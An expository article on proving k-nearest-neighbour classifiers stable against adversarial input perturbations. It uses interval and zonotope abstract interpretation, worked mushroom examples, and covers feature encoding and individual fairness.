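# Formal verification of k-nearest-neighbour classifiers against adversarial perturbations

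## What there is to prove about a nearest-neighbour classifier

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier labels a new input by finding the k training examples closest to it and taking the most common label among them. It is one of the simplest methods in machine learning and is still popular. Formal verification of a kNN classifier means proving that no change to an input, within a stated limit, can change the label. People want such proofs because a slight change, often too small for a person to notice, can make a program misclassify an input it had classified correctly. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Most of the research on them concerns neural networks, and Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that kNN has had less attention even though people use it in high-assurance settings.

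### The voting rule

Training a kNN classifier only involves storing the dataset. To classify an input, the classifier measures the distance from the input to every training point, keeps the k nearest points and counts their labels. The distance is usually Euclidean (the straight-line distance) or Manhattan (the sum of the absolute differences in each feature), and k is usually a small odd number.

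An invented dataset has four mushrooms and one feature, cap width in centimetres. The mushrooms at 4 and 5 are edible, and those at 7 and 10 are poisonous. A new mushroom measures 5.2, so its distances to the four are 1.2, 0.2, 1.8 and 4.8. With k = 1 its label is "edible". With k = 3 the neighbours are 4, 5 and 7, and "edible" wins by two votes to one. With k = 4 all four mushrooms vote and the result is a tie.

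Because a vote can end in a draw, the formal version of the rule returns the set of all labels that share the highest count. The classifier is a function $C$ from inputs to non-empty sets of labels, with $C(5.2)$ = {edible} for k = 3 and {edible, poisonous} for k = 4. An odd k prevents draws when there are two labels, but not when there are three, since three neighbours can have three different labels.

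Distances can tie too. A mushroom with a 6 cm cap is equally far from those with 5 cm and 7 cm caps, and for k = 1 the rule doesn't specify which of them votes. The points equally far from two training points form their bisector. An implementation needs a convention for breaking ties there, such as using the order of the stored data, and a cautious proof covers both outcomes.

### Stable is not the same as right

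The perturbation region $P(x)$ is the set of all altered versions of the input $x$ that an attacker may submit. A common choice lets every feature move by at most some amount $\tau$:

$$P(x) = \{\, w : |w_i - x_i| \le \tau \text{ for every feature } i \,\}.$$

The classifier is stable on $x$ when it gives one and the same label everywhere in the region, that is, when

$$\bigcup_{w \in P(x)} C(w) = \{l\}$$

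for some single label $l$. Let the cap width of the 5.2 cm mushroom move by up to 1 cm, so that the region runs from 4.2 to 6.2. For k = 3 the winning label changes only at 7, halfway between the mushrooms at 4 and 10, so the classifier is stable. For k = 1 the label flips at 6, inside the region, so it is not. For k = 4 the output never changes at all, but it is a permanent draw between two labels, and that does not count as stable.

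A proof of stability does not show that the label is correct. Suppose the mushroom is in fact poisonous, but the 3-neighbour classifier calls it edible, along with every version of it between 4.2 and 6.2. The proof would be valid and the label would still be wrong. Robustness is the stronger property that the classifier is stable and its label is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with built-in guarantees, makes the same point about a model that is "confidently wrong", where the certificate guarantees only that the model remains so for nearby inputs. Proving correctness requires the true label, and anyone who already had it for a live input would not need the classifier. Robustness figures therefore come from test sets with recorded labels, while for a live input a verifier can prove only stability.

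The literature is loose with these words. Many authors, Brau and colleagues among them, write "robust" for stability alone.

### Why sampling cannot settle the question

Trying lots of altered inputs can't prove that the label never changes, because a region of real numbers contains infinitely many of them. Computers store numbers with finite precision, which makes the set finite, but it can still be too large to check. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) considered one image of a handwritten 8 and let an attacker brighten its 84 lightest pixels. With 64-bit numbers, that gives more than $10^{1154}$ different images.

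Pulina and Tacchella (2010) observed in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* that random samples give at best a probabilistic guarantee. The probabilities can be very misleading. Suppose the region to be verified is a ten-dimensional box, with k = 1, Euclidean distance and two training points with different labels. Suppose also that the flat bisector between the two points cuts off one corner of the box, crossing each of the ten edges that meet there at its midpoint. The piece beyond the bisector then makes up $1/(2^{10} \cdot 10!)$ of the volume, about one part in 3.7 billion. A tester who draws a million random inputs has roughly a 0.03% chance of landing in it, but an attacker who works out where the bisector lies can choose an input there directly.

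This fits what Brau and colleagues report about neural networks, where harmful perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A deliberate search, or attack, is therefore a much better test than random sampling. It can show that a classifier is unstable but not that it is stable, because a failed search may have missed a harmful input.

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier takes a classifier, an input and a region around it, and tries to establish whether the classifier is stable in that region. The result is "proved" if every point in the region gets the same label as the input, "refuted" if some point gets a different label or a draw, and "undecided" if the method establishes neither. The most convincing evidence for a refutation is such a point, since anyone can run the classifier on it.

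A verifier is sound if it never reports an unstable input as stable, and complete if it reports every stable input as stable. An exact verifier is both sound and complete. Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "undecided" is sound and one that always answers "stable" is complete.

| Verifier | If it declares the input stable | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
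| Sound, not complete | The input is stable | The question stays open |
| Complete, not sound | The question stays open | The input is unstable |
| Exact | The input is stable | The input is unstable |

Many practical tools belong in the top row. For example, *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) uses a quick check before any slower analysis. The attacks it covers alter the training data rather than the input, but the same logic applies. If the check returns True, the prediction is safe, and if it returns False, the case needs further investigation.

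A sound but incomplete verifier can also prove a property false if it checks possible counterexamples on the real model. Pulina and Tacchella's tool, for example, analyses a simplified version of a neural network. When the simplified version seems to violate the property at some input, the tool runs the real network on that input. If the real network also violates the property, the property is false. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, caused by the simplification, and the tool refines the simplified version and tries again.

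Verifiers usually miss a few true cases in order to run faster. Patrick Cousot's introduction to the field, *Abstract Interpretation*, notes that complete tools are impossible for computer programs in general because the underlying questions are undecidable. For kNN with a fixed training set the questions are decidable, and Ranzato and colleagues have an exact method, but computing time remains a constraint. A sound but incomplete verifier can only underestimate how often the classifier is stable. If it certifies 80% of a test set, the classifier is stable on at least 80% of it.

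Brau and colleagues define "complete" differently, calling a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the prediction is not robust. Their definition therefore requires refutations instead of proofs.

### Abstract interpretation

The proofs still need a way to handle infinitely many inputs at once. Abstract interpretation does this by replacing sets of values with short descriptions and running the program on those.

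An abstract value is one such description, for instance the pair of bounds [0, 2]. A concretization map $\gamma$ takes each abstract value to the set it describes, so $\gamma([0,2])$ is the set of all real numbers from 0 to 2. An abstract domain is a family of descriptions together with this map. An abstract value $a$ over-approximates a set $S$ if $S \subseteq \gamma(a)$, and represents it exactly if the two sets are equal. An over-approximation may include extra members but can't omit any member of $S$, because a proof must cover every possible input.

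In a small example from Gehr and colleagues, the inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), the function is $f(x_1, x_2) = (2x_1 - x_2,\; x_2)$, and the claim is that the first output never falls below −2. The claim is true, since the first outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest box around the inputs has $x_1$ between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between 1 and 3. Over that box, $2x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −3 to 3, so the box is too coarse to prove the claim. The value −3 comes from the corner (0, 3), which is in the box but is not one of the inputs. Zonotopes, which unlike boxes can record some of the dependence between the two coordinates, are tight enough to prove the claim.

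The operations of the program need abstract versions too. An abstract operation $f^A$ is sound if its result covers everything that the real operation could produce:

$$\{\, f(x) : x \in \gamma(a) \,\} \subseteq \gamma(f^A(a)) \quad \text{for every abstract value } a.$$

It is exact if the two sides are equal. Composition preserves soundness. If $f^A$ covers every result of $f$, and $g^A$ covers every result of $g$ on whatever it receives, then applying $g^A$ after $f^A$ covers every result of applying $g$ after $f$. We can therefore build a sound version of a whole classifier by chaining sound versions of subtraction, absolute value, addition and comparison as the classifier does.

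Precision is harder to preserve. Interval subtraction is exact for two quantities that vary independently. But if $x$ lies in [0, 1], computing $x - x$ with intervals gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0, because the calculation ignores that both intervals describe the same number. This is a problem for kNN because every distance depends on the same input.

### A single label is a proof

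An abstract classifier $C^A$ takes an abstract value and returns a set of labels. It is sound if that set contains every label the real classifier could return on any input that the abstract value describes:

$$\bigcup_{w \in \gamma(a)} C(w) \subseteq C^A(a).$$

The method's central theorem assumes that $C^A$ is sound and that the abstract value $a$ over-approximates a non-empty region $R$. If $C^A(a)$ contains exactly one label $l$, then $C$ is stable over $R$ and assigns the label $l$ to every point in $R$.

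For the proof, take any input $w$ in $R$. Since $R \subseteq \gamma(a)$, soundness gives $C(w) \subseteq \{l\}$. A kNN classifier always returns at least one label, so $C(w) = \{l\}$.

Because the classifier returns a set of labels, the conclusion rules out ties as well as changes of label. A stable classification is also robust if $l$ is the true label, which can be checked only when that label is known.

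In the mushroom example, with k = 3 and inputs from 4.2 to 6.2, the distance to the mushroom at 4 lies in [0.2, 2.2], to the one at 5 in [0, 1.2], to the one at 7 in [0.8, 2.8] and to the one at 10 in [3.8, 5.8]. The mushroom at 10 is always farther away than the other three, so it is never among the three nearest. These four intervals therefore prove that "edible" wins by two to one for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

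The converse of the theorem fails. Take k = 1 and a 4 cm mushroom whose width may change by up to 1.7 cm either way, so the region runs from 2.3 to 5.7. The classifier is stable there because the label changes only at 6. The interval distances are [0, 1.7] to the mushroom at 4, [0, 2.7] to the one at 5 and [1.3, 4.7] to the poisonous one at 7. These intervals overlap, so an abstract classifier that uses only them cannot rule out the poisonous mushroom as the nearest and returns both labels. But the distance to the mushroom at 5 is 2.7 only when the width is 2.3, and the distance to the one at 7 is 1.3 only when the width is 5.7, so the two distances never occur together.

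Urban (2024), in the university course *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, calls a result that falls outside the expected output an "alarm". The alarm here is false because the analysis treats the distances as if they varied independently. The cause differs from that in the box example, since the interval from 2.3 to 5.7 represents the region exactly.

### Where the method came from

Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out abstract interpretation in 1977 as a general theory for analysing computer programs. Urban credits the 2018 work of Gehr and colleagues with first using it to verify the stability of neural networks. Pulina and Tacchella had run intervals through a neural network in 2010, but it was a small one, with a single hidden layer, that helped predict the position of a robot arm. They wanted to prove that its output stayed within safe bounds, which is not quite the same as stability.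 The advance in 2018 was largely in scale, as Gehr and colleagues could prove useful properties of image-recognition networks with 53,000 neurons.

In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) extended the approach to support vector machines, which classify an input by a weighted comparison with selected training points. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella then built a sound abstract kNN classifier on intervals and zonotopes in *Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (2023), and published an extended version in 2024. Their method is incomplete, so it fails to certify some stable inputs. In 2025, the exact method of Ranzato and colleagues removed this limitation.

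## Choosing the perturbation region and encoding the features

Even an exact verifier proves stability only over the perturbation region it is given. Whoever runs the verifier must first decide which altered inputs belong in that region and how to encode each feature as a number. These choices determine what a proof means in practice, and some make a proof much harder to obtain.

### The box and its units

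The usual choice is the region from the mushroom example, in which every feature may move by up to $\tau$ independently of the others. It is called the maximum-norm region because it limits only the largest single change, $\max_i |w_i - x_i|$. The region is a box whose sides all have length $2\tau$. The interval domain describes feature $i$ as $[x_i - \tau,\; x_i + \tau]$. The zonotope domain writes it as $x_i + \tau\epsilon_i$, where the noise symbol $\epsilon_i$ stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. Each feature has its own symbol because the attacker can move each one separately. Both descriptions cover exactly the points of the box, so neither loses any precision at this stage.

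The number $\tau$ means nothing without units. In raw data, a change of 1 could be a year of age or a dollar of income, and income would also swamp age in the distance. A common fix is to rescale each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i},$$

where $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the smallest and largest values of that feature in the data. Setting $\tau = 0.02$ then lets each feature move by 2% of its range in either direction. For mushroom caps between 4 and 10 cm, that is 0.12 cm. If ages run from 20 to 70 it is one year, and if incomes run from 0 to $500,000 it is $10,000. Adding one person with an income of $5 million would raise the income allowance to $100,000, although $\tau$ is still 0.02.

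Another convention is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) does this for neural networks and lets features move by 0.3, which is about 3.95 years of age in Adult, a dataset of US census records. If features were scaled by their range instead, 0.3 would mean 30% of the range, so radii from different papers are comparable only if the scaling matches. Rescaling also changes which training points are nearest, so it changes the classifier as well as the perturbation region.

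Some features have hard limits. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.01 with $\tau = 0.02$ gets the interval [−0.01, 0.03], which a verifier can cut to [0, 0.03] because brightness can't be negative. The region is still a box, but a smaller one, so there is less to prove. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, found that respecting such limits significantly improves the guarantees. Their classifiers work like kNN with k = 1, but use learned points in place of the training data. The cut is valid only if no real input can exceed the limit. For example, scaled mushroom width shouldn't be capped at 1 if 1 is just the largest width in the dataset, because wider mushrooms may well exist.

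### Regions that are not boxes

An attacker may instead be limited in the total change across all features, so that $\sum_i |w_i - x_i| \le \tau$. With two features, this region is a diamond. Intervals can't represent a diamond, so an interval-based verifier has to enclose it in the smallest possible box, which is the maximum-norm box with the same $\tau$. This is sound because stability over the box implies stability over everything inside it, but the verifier can fail to prove stability for inputs that are stable over the original region and not over the whole box.

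Suppose the input is (0, 0) and $\tau = 1$, with k = 1, Euclidean distance and two training points: (0, 0) with label A and (1.5, 1.5) with label B. The label changes on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1.5$. Inside the diamond, $w_1 + w_2$ never exceeds 1, so the classifier is stable. But the box also contains the corner (1, 1), which is closer to B. Even an exact verifier would report the box as unstable, but any counterexample would be spurious because it exceeds the attacker's budget.

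The mismatch grows quickly with the number of features $n$. The region fills only $1/n!$ of its box, which is half for two features and about one part in 3.6 million for ten.

Zonotopes can describe the two-feature diamond exactly if the features share noise symbols:

$$w_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{\tau}{2}(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2), \qquad w_2 = x_2 + \tfrac{\tau}{2}(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2).$$

A zonotope can represent the perturbation region exactly for two features but not for three, where the region is an octahedron. Every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and the octahedron's triangular faces are not. The octagon domain, which bounds the sums and differences of pairs of features, is also exact for two features, though slower than intervals. With three features, it allows each to change by $\tau/2$, for a total of $1.5\tau$, which exceeds the limit of $\tau$.

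The shape of the region is a separate choice from the distance the classifier uses to find neighbours. A classifier based on Euclidean distance can face an attacker confined to a box, for example. But the combination affects how hard an exact answer is to compute. Voráček and Hein worked this out for the minimum adversarial perturbation, the size of the smallest change that alters the label:

| Classifier's distance | Attacker's limit: sum of changes | Attacker's limit: Euclidean length | Attacker's limit: largest change |
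|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Euclidean | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Maximum norm | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Polynomial" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems this fast in the worst case. The box is the only one of the three shapes for which verification takes polynomial time under both of the usual kNN distances, which is a good reason to prefer it. These results are for classifiers that use a single nearest point, and larger values of k add further difficulties.

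### Turning categories into numbers

A feature such as colour has no natural order, but numbering red, green and blue as 1, 2 and 3 would place red closer to green than to blue. One-hot encoding avoids this by replacing a feature with $q$ categories by $q$ features, one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. Red becomes (1, 0, 0), green (0, 1, 0) and blue (0, 0, 1).

One-hot encoding puts any two different colours at a Manhattan distance of 2. A numerical feature scaled to [0, 1] adds at most 1 to the distance between two training points, so a mismatch in one category outweighs the largest possible difference in one numerical feature. Other encodings weigh categories differently, so a proof for one encoding does not carry over to another. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (2022) compares one-hot encoding with target encoding, which replaces each category with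 an average of the labels recorded for it, and reports that the choice affects both accuracy and fairness.

A radius makes little sense for one-hot features. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a radius of 0.3 would let (1, 0, …, 0) become (0.7, 0.3, 0, …, 0), which still looks most like the original category, while 0.9 would admit (0.9, 0.9, …, 0.9), which is not a category. No radius below 1 lets the attacker reach another category. To let a colour feature vary, a box must allow the whole interval [0, 1] for each colour the attacker may choose, so it also contains inputs that cannot exist. Pal, Ranzato and colleagues (2022) give examples in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs*. The smallest box around the codes for red and green also contains (0.3, 0.7, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

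Such impossible inputs can prevent a proof of stability. Take k = 1, Manhattan distance and three training objects: a red one and a green one, both of size 1.5 and labelled A, and a blue one of size 1, labelled B. The input has size 1 and may be red or green. In both cases the object of the same colour is 0.5 away and the blue one is 2 away, so the label is always A. But the box also includes a colourless object, (0, 0, 0), of size 1. It is 1.5 away from the red and green objects and only 1 away from the blue one, so its label is B, and no verifier, however precise, can prove stability over the box.

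Intervals have a further problem with categories. Let the training set contain two red objects, one of size 1 with label A and one of size 3 with label B. The input may have any colour and any size from 0 to 1. Its colour adds the same amount to both distances and its size is always 2 units closer to the first object's, so for k = 1 the label is always A. The interval calculation covers the region with four intervals [0, 1], one for the size and three for the colour:

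- Distance to the first object: [0, 1] + [0, 1] + [0, 1] for colour and [0, 1] for size, which gives **[0, 4]**.
- Distance to the second object: [0, 1] + [0, 1] + [0, 1] for colour and [2, 3] for size, which gives **[2, 6]**.

These intervals overlap, so the abstract classifier returns both labels. Excluding the impossible colours would not fix this. A real colour adds either 0 or 2 to each distance, so the true distances run from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 5, which still overlap. Intervals don't record that the colour is the same in both distances. With zonotopes, which do, the verifier can prove this case because the shared terms cancel when it subtracts one distance from the other. However, if each one-hot feature has its own noise symbol, the zonotope describes the same box as the intervals, and that box still contains the colourless object.

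### One subproblem per category

Splitting the region by category solves both problems. The verifier creates one subregion for each colour the attacker may choose, within which only the numerical features vary. It then runs the abstract classifier on each subregion and collects the labels. Every input in the original region lies in one of the subregions, so if the verifier collects only one label, the classifier is proven stable over the whole region.

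In the example with two red objects, the distances for a red input lie in [0, 1] and [2, 3]. For a green or blue input, they lie in [2, 3] and [4, 5]. The first object is closer in every case, which proves that the label is always A. The colourless object from the earlier example is also excluded, since it belongs to no subregion.

Splitting can also refute stability. If the verifier proves label A for every red input in the region and label B for every green one, the classifier is unstable there.

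The drawback of splitting is the number of subproblems. If the attacker may alter $p$ categorical features with at most $m$ categories each, there are up to $m^p$ combinations, and each needs a separate run. One feature with three colours needs three runs, but three features with ten categories each need 1,000, and six such features need a million. The verifier can stop as soon as it finds two different labels, because the proof has then failed. It can also split only some of the features and leave the rest as intervals, which is sound but less precise.

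If the numerical features are fixed, each subregion is a single input, so the verifier can run the ordinary classifier on every combination and get an exact result. If they vary, the interval or zonotope calculation may still be too coarse within a subregion, in which case the verifier can also split the numerical ranges.

An alternative is an abstract domain designed for one-hot features. For decision trees, *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) constrains the box so that each one-hot feature is 0 or 1 and the features that encode the same categorical variable sum to 1. For support vector machines, Pal and colleagues store two values for each one-hot feature, one for when its category is chosen and one for when it isn't. This describes the choice between red and green exactly. Splitting needs no new domain, so it is easier to add to an existing kNN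 verifier.

### Individual fairness as stability

The altered inputs in a region can also represent other people whom the classifier ought to treat in the same way, rather than changes made by an attacker. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues set out the principle of individual fairness, that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar classifications. In their version, the classifier assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and the distributions for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people.

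A kNN classifier returns labels instead of probabilities, so verifiers use a simpler definition of fairness in which two people either count as similar or do not. Let $P_S(x)$ be the set of everyone similar to a person $x$. The classifier is fair to $x$ if everyone in $P_S(x)$ gets the same output as $x$. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella point out that this is the same as stability over $P_S(x)$, so a stability verifier can prove it without modification. Under their definition, any constant output is fair, even a tie, whereas stability as defined above requires a single label. A proof of stability is therefore always a proof of fairness.

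Ruoss and colleagues proposed a similarity rule that work on kNN has adopted under the name Noise-Cat. Two people are similar if they meet three conditions:

1. Each numerical feature differs by at most $\epsilon$.
2. Sensitive categorical features, such as race or gender, may take any value.
3. All other categorical features are identical.

Suppose a 40-year-old woman applies for a loan, and ages in the dataset run from 20 to 70. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and gender as the sensitive feature, the region contains women and men aged 39 to 41 who have the same type of job as she does and whose other numerical features differ from hers by at most 2% of each feature's range. The verifier splits this region into one box per gender. With $\epsilon = 0$, it only has to classify the woman and an otherwise identical man, so the answer is exact.

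The number of boxes depends only on the sensitive features. One-hot encoding expands COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, from 10 features to about 370, but if race is the only sensitive feature, there is still only one box per race. The extra features do slow down each distance calculation.

The definition of Noise-Cat varies somewhat between papers. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella define it as a union, in which two people may differ in their numerical features or in their sensitive categories but not in both. Under that rule, a 41-year-old man is not similar to the 40-year-old woman. A proof for the larger region of Ruoss and colleagues also holds for the union, but a proof for the union may not hold for the larger region, so fairness percentages under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

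Individual fairness is also quite a weak guarantee. If k equals the size of the training set, every applicant gets the most common label in the data, which satisfies the definition but doesn't help decide who should get a loan. Ruoss and colleagues similarly point out that treating everyone equally badly does not violate individual fairness. The proof also does not allow for errors in the training labels, a problem that Li, Wang and Wang address in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023).

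Correlated features are a more serious problem. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls it too permissive to compare only people who are identical apart from their sensitive features, because other features, such as zip code, can be highly correlated with ethnicity. A lender's classifier could ignore race, reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods and still pass this test. The survey also describes a stricter notion, counterfactual fairness, which compares a person with who they would have been if their sensitive feature were different. Their zip code might also differ, and working out how requires a causal model, which a kNN classifier does not provide.

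## Bounding distances with intervals and zonotopes

Once the perturbation region is a box, a verifier can run the classifier on the whole box at once. Because a kNN classifier starts by measuring distances, the verifier first computes the smallest and largest possible distance between each training point and an input in the box. It must then establish which training points are certainly closer than others. The bounds on a single distance are exact and easy to compute, but comparing two distances is harder, and intervals and zonotopes fail at it in different cases.

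### Interval arithmetic

The two usual distances need only four operations, which work on intervals as follows:

- Subtraction: $[l_1,u_1]-[l_2,u_2]=[l_1-u_2,\;u_1-l_2]$.
- Absolute value: $[l,u]$ stays as it is if $l\ge 0$ and becomes $[-u,-l]$ if $u\le 0$. If $l<0<u$, the result is $[0,\;\max(-l,u)]$.
- Power: $[l,u]^p=[l^p,u^p]$, provided that $l\ge 0$.
- Sum: $[l_1,u_1]+[l_2,u_2]=[l_1+l_2,\;u_1+u_2]$.

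Soundness is easy to check. For the sum, if $l_1\le x\le u_1$ and $l_2\le y\le u_2$, then adding the inequalities gives $l_1+l_2\le x+y\le u_1+u_2$.

The power rule needs non-negative numbers, so the absolute value has to come first. The general product rule in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) multiplies each endpoint of one interval by each endpoint of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four results. This rule treats the two factors as independent, so squaring [−1, 1] gives [−1, 1], even though a square is never negative. Taking the absolute value first gives [0, 1], and squaring that gives the correct interval, [0, 1].

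For a box around $x$ and a training point $y$ with $n$ features, the abstract Manhattan distance is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,[x_i-\tau,\;x_i+\tau]-y_i\,\big|,$$

where the training value $y_i$ counts as the interval $[y_i,y_i]$. The abstract squared Euclidean distance is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,[x_i-\tau,\;x_i+\tau]-y_i\,\big|^2.$$

For the input (2, 5) with $\tau=1$ and a training point at (6, 5), the difference in the first feature lies in [1, 3] − 6 = [−5, −3], so its absolute value lies in [3, 5]. The difference in the second lies in [4, 6] − 5 = [−1, 1], so its absolute value lies in [0, 1]. The Manhattan distance therefore lies in [3, 5] + [0, 1] = [3, 6], and the squared Euclidean distance lies in [9, 25] + [0, 1] = [9, 26].

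The Euclidean distance is the square root of this, but the verifier can leave the root out. For non-negative numbers, $a<b$ exactly when $\sqrt a<\sqrt b$, so squared distances rank the training points in the same order and the classifier picks the same neighbours. Taking the root would lose no precision with intervals, but zonotopes would have to approximate it. Leaving it out works only because each neighbour's vote counts equally, and a variant of kNN that weights neighbours by the inverse of their distance would need the actual distance.

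### Each interval is exact on its own

In the example, the Manhattan interval [3, 6] is exact. The input (3, 5) is at distance 3 from the training point, the input (1, 4) is at distance 6, and every distance in between also occurs.

For any box and any training point, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of distances. Each input feature occurs only once in the distance formula, and the attacker can set each feature independently, so one input in the box minimises every term at once and another maximises every term. Distance varies continuously between these two inputs, so every value in the interval is the distance from some input in the box to the training point.

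Ranzato and Zanella apply the same reasoning to support vector machines. A linear support vector machine can be written so that each input feature occurs once, which suits intervals well. It can also be written as a sum over the selected training points, in which each feature occurs once per point. A precise analysis of this second form would have to represent the correlation between all those occurrences.

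The exactness of interval bounds depends on the region being a box. Suppose the attacker may change two features of the input (0, 0) by a total of at most 1, and a training point lies at (3, 3). The true Manhattan distances run from 5 to 7. The allowed inputs form a diamond, and the smallest box around it also includes (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the computed interval is [4, 8].

Soundness also depends on exact arithmetic. A program that uses floating-point numbers has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or a rounding error could make it declare an unstable input stable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* cites evidence that neural networks verified over the real numbers may not be robust at the level of individual bits.

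### The dominance test

A dominance test takes two abstract distances and tries to establish that the first is certainly smaller. It may return "true" only if the first distance is smaller than the second for every input in the region. Otherwise it returns "unknown". For intervals, the test is

$$[l_1,u_1]<[l_2,u_2]\quad\text{if}\quad u_1<l_2.$$

This is how the intervals in the mushroom example excluded the mushroom at 10 cm, since 2.8 < 3.8.

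The inequality has to be strict. If the intervals are [0, 2] and [2, 3], some input might be exactly 2 away from both training points, and then either could be the neighbour that votes. An "unknown" result is not evidence that the second point is closer, because the test returns "unknown" in both directions when the two intervals overlap.

### Why overlapping intervals prove so little

Let the region be [−1, 1], with k = 1 and two training points, one at 2 with label A and one at 3 with label B. The bisector is at 2.5, well outside the region, so the label is always A. The interval distances are:

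- To the point at 2: |[−1, 1] − 2| = |[−3, −1]| = [1, 3].
- To the point at 3: |[−1, 1] − 3| = |[−4, −2]| = [2, 4].

These intervals overlap between 2 and 3, so the dominance test returns "unknown" and the verifier can't exclude label B. Squared Euclidean distance gives [1, 9] and [4, 16], which also overlap.

Both intervals are exact, so the loss must come from comparing them. As with the false alarm about the 4 cm mushroom, the cause is that intervals don't capture the fact that both distances depend on the same input $w$. The distances are $2-w$ and $3-w$, so the second is always larger by 1.

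How much this matters depends on where the training points lie. When both are on the same side of the region, as here, moving towards one also means moving towards the other. The intervals don't capture this, so they can separate the two points only if the gap between the points is wider than the region. When the points are on opposite sides, moving towards one means moving away from the other. The largest distance to the first point and the smallest distance to the second then occur at the same input, so the interval test is exact. For example, if the points are at −2 and 4.1, the distance intervals are [1, 3] and [3.1, 5.1], and the test correctly returns "true" even though the bisector, at 1.05, is only just outside the region.

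The same-side loss adds up over the features. If every training value lies outside the range that its feature can take, each Manhattan distance has an interval of width $2n\tau$. The verifier can then separate two training points only if their distances from the original input differ by more than $2n\tau$. With 100 features and $\tau=0.02$, the distances must differ by more than 4, which is unlikely for two close neighbours when each feature runs from 0 to 1.

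To fix this, the verifier has to track how both distances depend on the input until it has compared them. If it first reduces each distance to a set of possible numbers, it gets [1, 3] and [2, 4] again, even if it uses a more flexible shape. Convex polyhedra, for example, can describe any region with flat faces and no dents, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that a polyhedron in one dimension is simply an interval.

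### Zonotopes

The zonotope domain does this by writing each quantity as an affine form, which is a constant plus multiples of noise symbols:

$$\hat a=a_0+a_1\epsilon_1+\dots+a_m\epsilon_m,\qquad \epsilon_j\in[-1,1].$$

Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, describe each noise symbol as an independent component of the total uncertainty. If two quantities share a symbol, they are correlated. An affine form on its own is no more informative than an interval, since its range is just

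$$\Big[a_0-\sum_j|a_j|,\;\;a_0+\sum_j|a_j|\Big].$$

The benefit comes from several forms sharing symbols. Together they describe a zonotope, a flat-sided shape that is symmetric about its centre.

The verifier adds or subtracts two forms coefficient by coefficient, and it multiplies a form by a constant by multiplying every coefficient. These operations are exact and solve the $x-x$ problem. If $x$ lies in [0, 1], its form is $0.5+0.5\epsilon_1$, and subtracting this from itself gives 0 rather than [−1, 1].

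Adjé, Garoche and Werey (2014), in *Quadratic Zonotopes*, trace affine arithmetic to work by Comba and Stolfi in the 1990s, which aimed to avoid this kind of pessimism. They also point out that its computational complexity grows linearly with the number of noise symbols, whereas most domains that track relations between quantities have at least cubic complexity. Zonotopes are still widely used for neural networks, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls them a good trade-off between efficiency and expressivity.

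The dominance test for zonotopes subtracts first and bounds afterwards. The first distance is certainly smaller if the upper bound of the difference is negative:

$$\hat a<\hat b\quad\text{if}\quad (a_0-b_0)+\sum_j|a_j-b_j|<0.$$

In the failed example, the region [−1, 1] becomes $w=\epsilon_1$. Subtracting the training point at 2 gives $-2+\epsilon_1$, which is always negative, so its absolute value is $2-\epsilon_1$. In the same way, the distance to the point at 3 is $3-\epsilon_1$. The difference is

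$$(2-\epsilon_1)-(3-\epsilon_1)=-1.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ terms cancel, so the test returns "true" and the verifier has proved that the label is always A. Since $\epsilon_1$ ranges symmetrically around 0, one can also flip its sign in both forms and compare $2+\epsilon_1$ with $3+\epsilon_1$. Flipping it in only one form would be a mistake, because the difference between $2-\epsilon_1$ and $3+\epsilon_1$ is $-1-2\epsilon_1$, which can be as large as 1.

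Goubault and Putot give an example of why the shared symbol matters more than a tight shape. Their program takes an input $x$ in [−1, 1], computes $y=x+1$ if $x\ge 0$ and $y=x-1$ otherwise, and then subtracts $x$ from $y$. One zonotope represents $y$ as $\epsilon_1+\eta_1$, where $\epsilon_1$ is the input and $\eta_1$ is a new symbol. The difference is then $\eta_1$, which lies in [−1, 1]. Another zonotope encloses the possible pairs $(x,y)$ more tightly, but its new symbols have no connection to the input, so subtracting the input from $y$ gives the wider bound [−3, 3].

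### The absolute value of a zonotope

In the example above, the absolute value only changed a sign, because the training points lay outside the region. If a training value lies strictly inside the range of its feature, the difference can be positive or negative. Its absolute value then has a kink at 0, which no affine form can represent exactly.

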